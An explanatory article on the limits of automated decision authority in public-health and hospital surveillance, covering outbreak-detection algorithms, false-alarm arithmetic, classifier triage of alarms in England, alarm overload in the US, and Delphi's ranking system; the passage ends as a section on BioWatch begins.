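# Limits on automated decision authority in health surveillance systems

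## What health surveillance systems do and how their authority and errors are measured

A health surveillance system continuously collects and analyses health-related data to detect disease or danger in a population or a group of patients. Public health agencies use these systems to find outbreaks, and hospitals use them to find patients whose condition is getting worse. Software does much of the monitoring. It gathers news reports, compares each day's count of fevers or coughs with the usual count for the season, and calculates risk scores for patients on a ward. Often an epidemiologist or a nurse reviews the result and decides what to do, but software can also take the next step itself. A system's decision authority is whatever it may decide or do without a person's prior approval.

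*Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 2004) defines public health surveillance as the continuing work of collecting health data, interpreting them and passing them on so that someone can act. *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic response* (Togami, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two broad kinds of surveillance by the data they use. Indicator-based surveillance uses counts, such as cases or laboratory diagnoses. Event-based surveillance uses mostly unstructured reports, such as media articles, mailing lists and word from local communities.

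Syndromic surveillance also produces counts, but it monitors symptoms and health-care visits before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. It uses data such as patients' complaints on arrival at an emergency department, ambulance log sheets, and pharmacy sales of medicine. In Buehler and colleagues' definition, health department staff do the monitoring, assisted by automated data feeds and statistical signals.

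Hospital systems monitor patients who are already in care. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing editorial, lists scores that predict clinical deterioration, tools that prioritize patients, and automated warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He writes that nurses receive most of these signals but have the least say in the systems' design and evaluation. A nurse who doubts a warning can go to the bedside and examine the patient, while an epidemiologist who doubts a report from a distant province has to find someone there to ask and may wait a day for the answer.

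### One signal from collection to response

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) handles such reports, following a fictional one from "country X" through the whole procedure.

Health surveillance begins with collecting information. WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) platform gathers online news, social media posts, government websites and blogs, and uses language-processing tools to make them easier to screen. One item is a media article about unexpected deaths in a northern province, where many people have fever, vomiting and diarrhoea.

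In this example, detection happens when an analyst at headquarters notices the article and suspects cholera. The analyst looks for other reports of the same illness and compares the numbers with past trends. Cholera is unusual in that province, and the share of patients dying is high even for cholera. After talking to WHO's cholera specialists, the analyst treats the report as a signal, WHO's term for unverified information about a possible threat. Staff can instead discard a report as irrelevant, or watch it for up to one or two weeks and drop it if nothing more turns up.

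WHO verifies a signal by asking people on the ground. Headquarters passes it through the regional office to WHO's country office, which speaks to the health ministry and confirms the report the next day. The country's National Focal Point, an office that every state party to the International Health Regulations (the binding agreement on cross-border health threats) must keep reachable at all hours, also notifies WHO and adds that the outbreak is spreading. WHO now treats the signal as an event. It had a similar process before the current regulations. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) gives two reasons for that process: to start control measures quickly when a report is true, and to spare countries economic damage when it is unsubstantiated.

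Staff then assess the risk of every event. They consider the possible harm to health, the risk of international spread, the risk that other countries will restrict trade or travel, and whether the event is unusual. Here the team orders a deeper assessment because of the deaths and the spread, and it takes place within two to three days of verification. Based on that assessment, WHO posts the event on a closed website for governments and later, as cases keep rising, publishes a notice for everyone.

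The example leaves out the response, which is the purpose of all the other steps. Buehler and colleagues mention general precautions against infection and measures that depend on the diagnosis, such as preventive antibiotics or vaccination.

Software collects the article and helps to screen it, and people do everything after that. A system can therefore be almost fully automatic at one step and have no authority at the next, so "automated surveillance" is a poor description of such a system. WHO (2025) described the same division of labour when it launched a new version of EIOS, in which ministries use the software to find relevant content and authorities then verify and assess it.

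The terms for these stages overlap. An alarm is a machine's output when a measurement or score crosses a threshold. An alert, in the broad sense, is any message that a person or system sends to others to request attention or action. Some organisations use the word more narrowly. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* takes its definitions from a database of the medical charity MSF, which follows WHO's definitions. These limit "alert" to events that someone has verified and assessed and that require a response. By that standard, most alerts from hospital software are unverified signals.

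### Five levels of authority

The idea of grading automation comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Engineers still cite its ten-step scale, which runs from full human control to full computer control. A single scale doesn't suit a machine that does several jobs, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function in a system can have its own level of automation, anywhere from manual to automatic.

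Most surveillance systems do not need ten steps for each of four functions. A five-level scale adapted from this research is enough for them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level of authority | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collects data | Everything, from the first reading on | A database stores each day's laboratory results |
| Flags or ranks | Whether the flag means anything | A morning list puts the districts with unusual counts on top |
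| Recommends | Whether to take the proposed step | A screen proposes a blood test for a named patient |
| Acts unless a person stops it | Whether to stop the step in time | A warning to clinics goes out at noon unless an official withdraws it |
| Acts alone | What to repair afterwards | A phone message orders its recipient to stay at home |

The largest increase in authority is probably from recommending an action to acting unless stopped. A recommendation has no effect if nobody reads it, but a warning scheduled for noon goes out even if nobody has reviewed it. Staffing therefore changes how much authority a system has in practice, because a system that acts unless stopped acts alone when no official is on duty overnight. The formal level can also understate the authority of systems lower on the scale. If staff only have time for the first five patients on a list, the program that ranks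 the list largely determines which patients they get to.

Parasuraman and colleagues would choose the level of automation for each function by first asking how it affects the performance of the people involved, because automation changes their work as well as replacing some of it. They then ask how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. A detector with very low error rates could fail the first test if the staff who have to check it lose the habit of examining the data themselves.

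Closing an alarm is a decision, so software that discards a report before anyone has seen it has acted alone. Nearly every large system does some of this. WHO (2018) put its monthly intake at 500,000 pieces of information, which yielded 5,000 signals for screening, 300 events for investigation and 10 risk assessments (presumably the deeper kind, since every event gets an initial one). Software removed some of the 99% that never became signals, by deleting duplicates and filtering by keyword, and people removed the rest by hand, but WHO does not give separate figures for the two. WHO/Europe's *2025*, a review of that year, reports that regional staff analysed over 110,000 pieces of information between July and December and identified 35 new public health risks and 56 new events, or roughly one finding for every 1,200 items.

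Much of this discarding is harmless, since a second copy of the same article rarely adds anything. A keyword filter is riskier because it can discard an article that describes an illness in words missing from its list. Such mistakes are also hard to discover. People who receive a false warning can complain, but a wrongly discarded report comes to light only if the outbreak is detected some other way.

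### Error rates and the problem of rare events

Four quantities describe how often a detector is right. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real events. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real events. Buyers and builders tend to quote sensitivity and specificity, but the person responding to an alarm needs the positive predictive value, which can be very low even when the other two are high.

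Suppose software checks 100 towns once a day for 1,000 days, which makes 100,000 checks. An outbreak is beginning on 100 of those checks, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Outbreak | No outbreak | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| All checks | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Out of 1,089 alarms, 90 are real. That is a positive predictive value of about 8%, or one real outbreak for every eleven false alarms. The staff receive roughly one alarm a day and meet a real outbreak about every eleven days. Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. It makes a mistake on only one quiet check in a hundred, but there are 999 quiet checks for every outbreak, and the mistakes pile up. In general:

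positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the same detector and a base rate of 1 in 10, 9,000 of 9,900 alarms would be real, or 91%. An error rate measured during an epidemic is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform in a quiet year. In the earlier example, improving specificity would help more than improving sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would increase it to about 47%.

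Overall accuracy is misleading here because a system that never sounded an alarm would score higher than the detector. The detector is right on 98,991 of the 100,000 checks, just under 99%, while the silent system would be right on 99.9%. Accuracy is also misleading for judging the official who reviews the alarms. An official who closed all 1,089 without reading them would be right 92% of the time but would miss every outbreak.

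Bioterrorism was the reason for much of the American investment in surveillance at the time, but Buehler and colleagues concluded that the positive predictive value for attacks will stay near zero as long as attacks are extremely unlikely. A health department can lower the threshold for an alarm and catch more outbreaks, but more of its alarms will then be false. To improve one measure without worsening the other, it has to change the system, for instance by adding a new type of data or a better detection method. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed outbreak would do and how many investigators are available. Both can change from one month to the next, so Buehler and colleagues doubted that anyone could fix a single best balance.

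### Timeliness

A correct alarm can still come too late. Buehler and colleagues measure timeliness as the time from exposure to the cause of a disease to the start of a public health intervention. They mark the points in between: symptoms begin, the sick person buys medicine or sees a doctor, a shop or clinic records it, the record reaches the health department, an algorithm runs and raises an alarm, and staff open an investigation. Software can speed up the handling of records, but it cannot shorten the incubation period or the time people wait before seeing a doctor.

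Giving software the authority to act on its own alarms saves, at most, the time people now spend checking an alarm before they intervene. In WHO's cholera example, verification took a day and the deeper assessment took another two or three. Whether those three or four days are worth saving depends on the disease and on how many false reports the checking would have caught.

### Why the truth is often missing

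Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which alarms were real. For outbreaks this is often uncertain, partly because identifying an outbreak takes judgment. Buehler and colleagues point out that an unusual count can justify an investigation but does not establish an outbreak. Local officials confirm one when they judge that the change in disease warrants public health attention, which depends on the severity of the disease, public concern and the resources available to respond. The same twelve cases of diarrhoea might be judged an outbreak in one county but not in the next, so the same alarm could count as true in one and false in the other.

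Missed outbreaks are even harder to count because the system has no record of them. Measuring sensitivity therefore requires a second, high-quality source of information. One method, capture-recapture, estimates the number of unseen events from the overlap between two independent sources. Suppose a syndromic system finds 40 outbreaks, doctors' telephone calls reveal 30, and 20 appear in both. The system caught 20 of the 30 outbreaks reported by telephone, so it is estimated to catch two-thirds of all outbreaks. Its 40 detections would then imply a total of about 60 outbreaks, of which 10 escaped both sources. The estimate depends on the two sources being independent. If the same busy clinics feed both, the overlap will be large and the estimate of missed outbreaks too low.

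Sensitivity to very rare events is hard to measure directly because there may be no real events to count. Evaluators can instead add simulated outbreaks to real historical data and check whether the system detects them, or test the system on common events such as the winter rise in influenza. Buehler and colleagues recommend both methods but warn that simulations cannot reproduce the variety of real events. A sensitivity figure for anthrax based on simulated outbreaks therefore depends as much on the simulation as on the detector.

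Hospitals have better records, but an alarm's errors can be difficult to measure there because the alarm can change the outcome it predicts. If staff give antibiotics after a sepsis alarm and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the alarm may have been false. Staff often cannot tell which from that patient's record alone.

### Automation bias, alarm fatigue and drift

The usual safeguard against false alarms is human review, in which a person checks an alarm or recommendation before it takes effect. Its value depends on how people behave over months of working with the system, and on whether the system's error rates stay the same.

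Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss or fail to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Limongi illustrates omission with an inexperienced professional who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing.

Alarm fatigue is the loss of response to alarms after many false or useless ones. Limongi gives the example of a night nurse who receives a third sepsis alarm for patients she has examined and considers stable. After weeks of such alarms, she dismisses them by reflex. Public health offices face the same risk, and Buehler and colleagues tell evaluators to ask whether a department ever failed to respond to a real event because false alarms had made it complacent or overworked.

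Drift is a change in the data or the world that makes a system's earlier error rates no longer hold. For example, a hospital may switch to new diagnosis codes, or a pharmacy may discount its cough medicine and sell twice as much to healthy people. The software keeps running after such changes, and its documented error rates go uncorrected unless someone keeps comparing its alarms with what actually happened.

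## Outbreak alarms from routine health records in England and the United States

England and the United States both use national syndromic surveillance. Public Health England (PHE) ran the English service until the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) took it over in 2021. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) describes the service as it worked in the mid-2010s. Each day, software turned records from a telephone helpline, family doctors and emergency departments into more than 12,000 counts, such as calls about diarrhoea from one region, and checked every count.

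In the United States, state and local health departments share a platform that the CDC runs, and they analyse the data with a program called ESSENCE. Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021) report in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* that nearly 6,000 health facilities send emergency department records to the platform each day.

In both countries, software may flag a count, but people decide whether the flag means anything. Because there are so many flags, researchers have also tried to automate part of the sorting. The English team trained a program on its analysts' past decisions. A group at Carnegie Mellon University replaced alarms with software that ranks the data.

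### How the software recognises an unusual count

All the detection methods estimate how many cases to expect today and how much that number normally varies. They raise an alarm when the actual count is too far above the expected one. They differ mainly in how much past data they use.

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the CDC adopted as its standard after the attacks of September 2001, needs only about a week of history. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, set out its rules. The simplest is C1:

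C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous 7 days) ÷ standard deviation of those 7 days

The standard deviation measures how widely the seven counts are spread. The alarm sounds when C1 is above 3. C2 uses the same formula but leaves out the two most recent days, so that the first cases of a growing outbreak do not raise the threshold for the next ones. C3 takes the C2 values for the last three days, subtracts 1 from each, treats negative results as zero and adds them up. The C3 alarm sounds when the total is above 2.

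If an emergency department saw 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5 and 5 patients with fever over the past week, the mean would be 5 and the standard deviation 1.3, so C1 would raise an alarm at 9 patients. After a steadier week of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 4, the mean would still be 5, but the standard deviation would be only 0.6 and the threshold would fall to 7.

Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, list this instability among the weaknesses of C2, which the CDC's platform used at the time. C2 also ignores the day of the week, so clinics that close at weekends produce a burst of alarms on Mondays and Tuesdays. For rare conditions, the standard deviation is zero after a week without cases, so programmers have to set a minimum to avoid dividing by zero. With a minimum of 0.2, one patient is five standard deviations above normal and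 triggers a high-level alarm.

Cumulative sums are better suited to outbreaks that grow slowly. They add up small excesses from one day to the next:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + z − k)

In this formula, z is the number of standard deviations by which today's count exceeds the expected count, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when the sum S exceeds a limit h. With k at 1.04 and h at 2.26, a count that stays two standard deviations above expected gives sums of 0.96, 1.92 and 2.88, so the alarm sounds on the third day. A rule that requires a single day three standard deviations above expected would never raise an alarm in this case.

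The Farrington method uses several years of data. PHE applied it to weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed infections. It fits a regression, a formula that predicts the count from the date:

log(expected count) = starting level + trend × week number + effect of the season

The original version looks only at weeks close to the same date in earlier years, and includes the trend only if it is statistically significant. The 2013 revision, known as Farrington Flexible, divides the whole year into ten seasonal periods and almost always includes a trend. It also gives less weight to past weeks with exceptionally high counts, because an old outbreak would otherwise make the expected count too high and help to conceal a new one. The result is an exceedance score:

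score = (actual count − expected count) ÷ (upper limit − expected count)

A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm. If the expected count is 20 cases and the upper limit is 32, then 29 cases score 0.75 and 35 cases score 1.25.

In 2013 PHE introduced its own method for daily data, RAMMIE ("rising activity, multilevel mixed effects, indicator emphasis"). It is also a regression, and it predicts each day's count from the day of the week, the month and whether the day is a public holiday, adjusting for the number of clinics that sent data. The full version fits local, regional and national counts together. In the simplified version that Noufaily and colleagues tested, a count triggers an alarm if it is larger than three and more than three standard deviations above the expected count. (The paper prints the rule with the actual and expected counts swapped.) In daily use RAMMIE has two thresholds.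 According to *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data*, one uses the past two years to find counts that are high for the season, and the other uses the past two weeks to find sudden rises.

### How often the methods are right

Since nobody has a complete list of real outbreaks, researchers usually test these methods on simulated ones. In the broadest comparison, *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) ran 21 methods, not including RAMMIE, on 231,000 artificial series of weekly counts. In the table, an outbreak counts as detected if at least one alarm sounds before it ends.

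| Method | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 25.1% |
| Cumulative sum | 44.0% | 80.5% | 9.5% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.0% |
| Farrington Flexible | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |

Farrington Flexible rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the outbreaks. The cumulative sum method detected four in five outbreaks but also raised an alarm in almost half of the weeks without one. Bédubourg and Le Strat used the default settings of a standard software package and warn that other settings would give different results. They still concluded that no method was good enough to monitor a large surveillance system reliably.

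The values in the last column are higher than they would be in routine use, because outbreaks took up 6.2% of the weeks in the simulation, far more than most health departments see for most diseases. If outbreaks took up 1 in 1,000 weeks, Farrington Flexible would have a positive predictive value of about 2% instead of 58%, at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Noufaily and colleagues tested detection methods for daily surveillance on 16 artificial series with added outbreaks of four sizes. The series resembled the range of English data, from common complaints such as diarrhoea to rare ones such as rubella. Specificity averaged 98.1% for Farrington Flexible, 95.3% for RAMMIE, 92.2% for C1 and 83.4% for C2. Of the more specific methods, RAMMIE was the most likely to detect an outbreak at all, and it typically did so two to three days earlier. WHO's deeper risk assessment takes about that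 long in the cholera example, so the choice of method can affect speed as much as skipping a human check.

C2 did much worse in this test than in the French one. A likely reason is that Noufaily and colleagues ran it on overlapping seven-day totals. Consecutive totals share six of their seven days, so they vary little and the threshold ends up too low. An error rate for EARS is therefore hard to interpret without the data and settings that produced it.

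In England, even small error rates would produce many false alarms. Across 12,000 series without outbreaks, a specificity of 95.3% would mean about 560 false alarms a day, and 98.1% would mean about 230. PHE's analysts received about 100 alarms a day. The difference probably comes partly from a further step in which RAMMIE gives some alarms priority, and partly from the simulation, where three of the 16 artificial series accounted for much of RAMMIE's poor specificity. Software had already discarded many unusual counts before analysts saw the rest.

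### What moving a threshold does

The alarm threshold in a rule such as C1 is a chosen number of standard deviations. Suppose C1 checks 12,000 independent series each day, nothing is wrong in any of them, and the counts follow a bell curve. If the standard deviations were known exactly, a threshold of 3 would produce about 16 false alarms a day. But C1 estimates each standard deviation from seven days of data, and the estimate is often too low, so the same threshold produces about 190. A threshold of 2 produces about 660 a day, and a threshold of 4 produces about 60.

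Extreme daily counts occur more often than a bell curve predicts. In military clinics that saw four to six cases of a given syndrome a day, Tokars and colleagues had to set C2's threshold at 3.9 to keep alarms down to 1% of days. If the counts had followed a bell curve, about 3.4 would have been enough. Users of the CDC's platform could choose an alarm rate between 0.1% and 2%. On the 2.7 million daily counts in the Tokars study, the lowest rate would produce 2,700 alarms and the highest 54,000.

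A stricter threshold also misses more outbreaks. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested the Farrington method with 200 different settings on malaria data from north-western Ethiopia. When the settings caught every malaria event, at most 26% of the alarms were real, and when every alarm was real, the settings caught at most 40% of the events. The researchers' compromise caught 83% of events, 53% of them in time, and about half of its alarms were real. Whoever picks the setting therefore decides how many outbreaks the department may miss, perhaps years before anyone sees a particular alarm.

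A better method can partly avoid this trade-off between detection and alarm rate. Tokars and colleagues kept the alarm rate at 1% and changed C2 in four ways: they lengthened the baseline from 7 days to 28, treated weekdays and weekends separately, adjusted for total visits, and raised the minimum standard deviation to 1. They then added artificial cases to single days of real data. The share of these artificial spikes that C2 detected rose from 41% to 82% in the military clinics and from 40% to 65% in hospital emergency departments. Because emergency departments are busy all week, the best version for them did not separate weekdays from weekends. The percentages may not carry over to real epidemics, which are harder to simulate than one-day spikes. Still, the improvement at an unchanged alarm rate is good evidence that a health department should look at its formula before it hires more people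 to read alarms or lets software close them.

### England's two-stage assessment

PHE had a written procedure for deciding which alarms mattered. Lake and colleagues say this was unusual, and that in their experience most other countries relied on expert opinion and documented little of it.

An analyst first gave the alarm up to three points on each of four questions: how large the excess was, whether the alarm repeated a recent one, whether several of the record systems had raised alarms at once, and whether the rise went against the national trend. The analyst then decided whether to call in a consultant epidemiologist, based on the total and anything else that seemed relevant, such as a conversation with local staff. The consultant's stage added four more questions, about the season, geographical clustering, age groups and the severity of illness. The alarm finally became an "Alert", which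 PHE passed on to public health colleagues, or a "Monitor", or a "No-action".

The points informed the decision but did not determine it. Alarms that ended as Alerts averaged 6.8 out of 12 at the first stage, compared with 5.0 for those that ended as No-action, but some alarms with low scores still became Alerts.

PHE recorded every assessment, and Lake and colleagues obtained all 67,505 entries from August 2013 to October 2015. People had marked 62 as Alert, just under 0.1%, and 380 as Monitor. The remaining 67,063 counted as No-action, mostly because the decision field was blank. Analysts had added roughly one entry in a thousand, about 70 in total, by hand after noticing something in the data that had not triggered an alarm. This suggests that analysts who only answered alarms would have missed things they considered worth recording.

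### Letting a classifier close alarms

Lake and colleagues asked whether a program could learn to predict the final decision. Their main candidate was a naive Bayes classifier, which works by counting. For each of 25 facts about an alarm, the program finds how often that fact occurred among past Alerts, past Monitors and past No-actions. For a new alarm it multiplies the frequencies together:

probability of a decision ∝ share of past alarms with that decision × frequency of fact 1 given that decision × frequency of fact 2 given that decision × …

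The method then picks the decision with the highest probability. It is called "naive" because it treats the facts as unrelated once the decision is known, so it double-counts facts that usually occur together, such as a high first-stage score and a high final score. The team split the records into ten parts and predicted the decisions in each part with a program trained on the other nine.

| People decided | Classifier: Alert | Classifier: Monitor | Classifier: No-action | Total |
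|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 | 22 | 8 | 62 |
| Monitor | 42 | 269 | 69 | 380 |
| No-action | 30 | 469 | 66,564 | 67,063 |
| Total | 104 | 760 | 66,641 | 67,505 |

The classifier matched the human decision 99.1% of the time. A program that marked everything No-action would have managed 99.3%.

Lake and colleagues proposed showing the analyst the classifier's probabilities, for instance 1% Alert, 3% Monitor and 96% No-action, and leaving the decision to people. The classifier would then only make recommendations, with some risk of automation bias, which researchers have measured mostly in clinical experiments. The table can also be used to work out what would happen if the classifier had more authority.

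If PHE had let the classifier close every alarm it labelled No-action, people would have had 864 alarms left to review, about one a day instead of 100. The classifier would have closed 77 (17%) of the 442 alarms that people had marked Alert or Monitor. Eight of the 77 were Alerts, or one every three or four months.

These losses would be hard to notice. Of the 66,641 closed alarms, one in 865 would be a mistake by the analysts' standard, and one in 8,300 would be a lost Alert. A supervisor who reviewed 100 randomly chosen closed alarms would have about an 11% chance of finding a mistake.

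The team tried four other classifiers. Two allow for links between the facts. The "tree-augmented" classifier uses one set of links for all decisions, and the "multinet" fits a separate set for each decision. The other two are variants of these that predict the rare decisions more readily. Applying the same closing rule to all five classifiers gives the following results.

| Classifier | Alarms left for people | Alerts closed (of 62) | Monitors closed (of 380) |
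|---|---|---|---|
| Multinet | 343 | 32 | 206 |
| Tree-augmented | 448 | 14 | 141 |
| Tree-augmented, adjusted for rare decisions | 653 | 11 | 98 |
| Naive Bayes | 864 | 8 | 69 |
| Multinet, adjusted for rare decisions | 1,266 | 2 | 57 |

Lake and colleagues recommended naive Bayes because it labelled the most Alerts correctly, 32 against 24 for the adjusted multinet. That criterion is sensible for a program that only gives advice. The adjusted multinet looks better for a program that can close alarms, because it would have closed two Alerts instead of eight while adding only one review every other day.

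All of these savings are overstated because the classifiers relied partly on human judgments. Their 25 inputs include the analyst's first-stage scores, the consultant's scores, and whether the consultant wrote a summary. The most informative input was whether the analyst had called in a consultant. A person had usually assessed an alarm before the program could have closed it, so the program's decision partly repeated that person's view.

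The records suggest that the classifier might even have added work. Only about 570 of the 67,505 alarms have second-stage scores, so the analysts' first look had already left fewer alarms than the 864 that naive Bayes would have sent for review. Most of the labour is in that first look, and the classifier needs its results. A fair test would use only the information available to the software before anyone opens the alarm, such as the syndrome, the place, the date and the size of the excess. Lake and colleagues do not report such a test. A classifier limited to that information would probably do a good deal worse, because the size of the excess, the most informative of the first-stage scores, was only about a third as informative about the decision as the call to the consultant.

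The test also treats the human decisions as correct. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether each alarm deserved its label, and that different analysts may have judged similar alarms differently. Some of the 77 closed alarms may have been harmless, and some that both the staff and the program dismissed may have been real outbreaks. The test therefore measures the program's agreement with PHE's staff, but cannot show which was better at finding disease.

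Their strongest reason for keeping people involved is that the training records contain no examples of a new disease. COVID-19 soon created this problem for detection formulas as well as classifiers. Infections spread so fast and testing changed so often that the weekly Farrington method was of limited use. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (2025) describes how the English authorities rebuilt it during the epidemic. The new version used eight weeks of data instead of several years and adjusted for the number of tests. From July 2020 it produced routine reports on 316 local areas for local health protection teams to act on.

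UKHSA still leaves the assessment to people. Its syndromic service has added ambulance calls and the online version of the NHS 111 helpline, and now has six national systems. Each working day the service analyses records of more than 200,000 patient contacts, and staff assess the risk posed by more than 50 statistical exceedances, compared with about 100 alarms a day in the earlier period. The agency's public descriptions do not indicate that a classifier closes any of them. UKHSA's public dashboard, *Syndromic surveillance*, shows data from three of the systems.

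### Alarm overload in the United States

The American platform produces far more alarms than the English one. In *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?*, Coletta and Zhou (2019) counted about 35,000 unchecked alarms, which they call "alerts", each week on the national system and up to 5,000 on some local ones. Some states have an orderly way of passing them to local departments for review, but many lack the staff to do so. Coletta and Zhou report that practitioners frequently ignore the alarms.

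ESSENCE users can reduce the number of alarms by limiting the list to certain series or, at the national level, to alarms with at least five to ten cases. A statistical adjustment also controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which would otherwise grow with the number of series tested. "False" here means only that chance could explain the alarm. If the count jumps because a hospital changes the way it records fever, the adjustment does not remove the alarm, because the jump is real.

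Burkom and colleagues describe the alarms as a way to direct the attention of a small staff, and report that successful users do not base a public health response on them alone. Those users value the methods more for following a known outbreak or checking a rumour. Formally, people keep all the authority. But if staff have stopped reading the alarms, the detection method no longer contributes to their decisions, and its published sensitivity does not indicate how many outbreaks the department will catch.

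### Delphi's ranking system

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon, collects public health data from across the United States and passes on notable changes to health officials, modellers and journalists. Some of these changes are outbreaks and others are data errors. Delphi used to rely on alarms too. Its 2024 paper *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* reports that using one formula for all the data missed important events in series it did not fit, and that adjusting hundreds of series by hand was tedious. The group, which says its volume of data had grown a thousandfold in three years, switched the alarms off.

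*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail why the reviewers gave up on alarms. One version produced tens of thousands of alarms a day. Grouping them by indicator shortened the list but hid important ones, because nobody could tell in advance which grouping would make sense. The alarms also had no measure of importance that could be compared across data series, so trivial and serious alarms looked the same. On an uneventful day, reviewers could not tell whether the country was healthy or the thresholds were wrong.

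So they went back to searching the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They missed events in smaller regions and in indicators that did not appear first on the screen. Some people who relied on Delphi had expected every region to have a chance of systematic inspection, which this kind of search could not provide.

Those same people would not accept a closed loop, in which software detects an event and reports it without human review. They worried that an opaque program would overlook their regions, because earlier methods had put places with small counts at a disadvantage. Reviewers also knew things that were not in the data. When hospitals change the rules for recording admissions, the numbers can jump as if an outbreak had begun. A model might take several days to adapt, while a person who has heard of the new rule can explain the jump at once. Liability was also a concern.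 Delphi therefore agreed that a person would verify every output.

The replacement scores each data point by how far it departs from its expected value and ranks the most surprising series first. It handles up to 5 million points a day. Because the scores are comparable across places and indicators, reviewers can start at the top of the list and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth reviewing. For each item, they record the type of event, its severity, and whether the point flagged by the software was the actual source.

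### The three-month test

The team registered its measures in advance and then tested the system during three months of ordinary work. It added features one at a time, in phases of three to four weeks: first filters, then a map and a panel that summarised the scores by region and indicator, and finally a display of how the scores had changed as data providers revised their figures.

The headline result is that reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute with the ranking as when they searched by hand. The abstract describes this as a comparison with "traditional alert-based methods", but the reviewers had already abandoned alarms by the time they were searching by hand, so nobody measured how much faster the ranking is than a working alarm system. The gain over an earlier, bare version of the ranking was five-fold according to the results section and six-fold according to the conclusion.

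Much of the improvement seems to come from removing clerical work. Reviewers had found one or two events per session by hand, and one complained about time lost to scrolling, sorting and documenting. With the new system they recorded up to 49. The time they spent on each row went up as the team added features, so they didn't reach that number by skimming. They also began to notice patterns they had never recorded when searching by hand, such as repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several counties of Puerto Rico.

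The 54-fold figure does not measure accuracy or show how many important events the reviewers missed. An "event" could be a data error or a rise in disease, and minor events counted as much as major ones. As evidence of quality, Joshi and colleagues point out that reviewers corrected none of their entries during the test, compared with at least three corrections over a similar period with the bare ranking. This is weak evidence, because reviewers can't correct mistakes they never notice. However, a later check found that the wider patterns corresponded to notable public health events.

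The project also had only three reviewers, and two of them belonged to the core team that had spent 18 months designing the system. They knew it well and had reason to want it to succeed, and a tool shaped around their habits may suit other people less. No separate group used the old method at the same time, so practice, a different season or a run of bad data could account for part of the gain. However, the test took place in real working conditions, including unplanned data outages, and the reviewers voluntarily kept using the system afterwards. These facts are better evidence of its usefulness than the 54-fold figure.

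### What reviewers miss in a ranking

The software sets no threshold for a ranked list, so the effective cutoff is wherever the reviewer stops reading. Even the 49 events of the busiest session are a tiny fraction of 5 million data points. The system only flags or ranks, but because the list is too long to finish, its order largely determines what people see.

This cut-off changes from day to day. Suppose a cluster of hepatitis in a small county has the tenth-highest score on Tuesday, and the reviewer reads 40 rows. On Wednesday a data provider sends faulty figures for 300 counties, which all score higher and push the cluster down to 310th place. A fixed threshold would have triggered an alarm for the cluster on both days. The reviewer might not have reached Wednesday's alarm, but it would have stayed on a list as unanswered. With a ranked list, there is no record that a row went unread unless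 the system logs how far the reviewer got.

Delphi's filters help with this problem because reviewers can remove a faulty source or an indicator that its provider no longer maintains, but a filter also hides whatever else the source contains. The map shows high scores by county wherever they rank on the list, which gives small regions another chance to be noticed. Neither feature shows how many important events remain unread. Reviewers could estimate that number by examining a random sample of rows below the point where they normally stop. Joshi and colleagues report no such sample, so the test does not show whether small regions now fare better than they did when reviewers chose where to look.

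## BioWatch and the attempt to automate the detection of airborne pathogens

BioWatch is a US network of air samplers meant to detect a biological attack before anyone falls ill. It averaged about one alarm a month in its first twelve years, whereas syndromic systems send analysts more alarms than they can read. Local officials had to decide how to respond to each BioWatch alarm.

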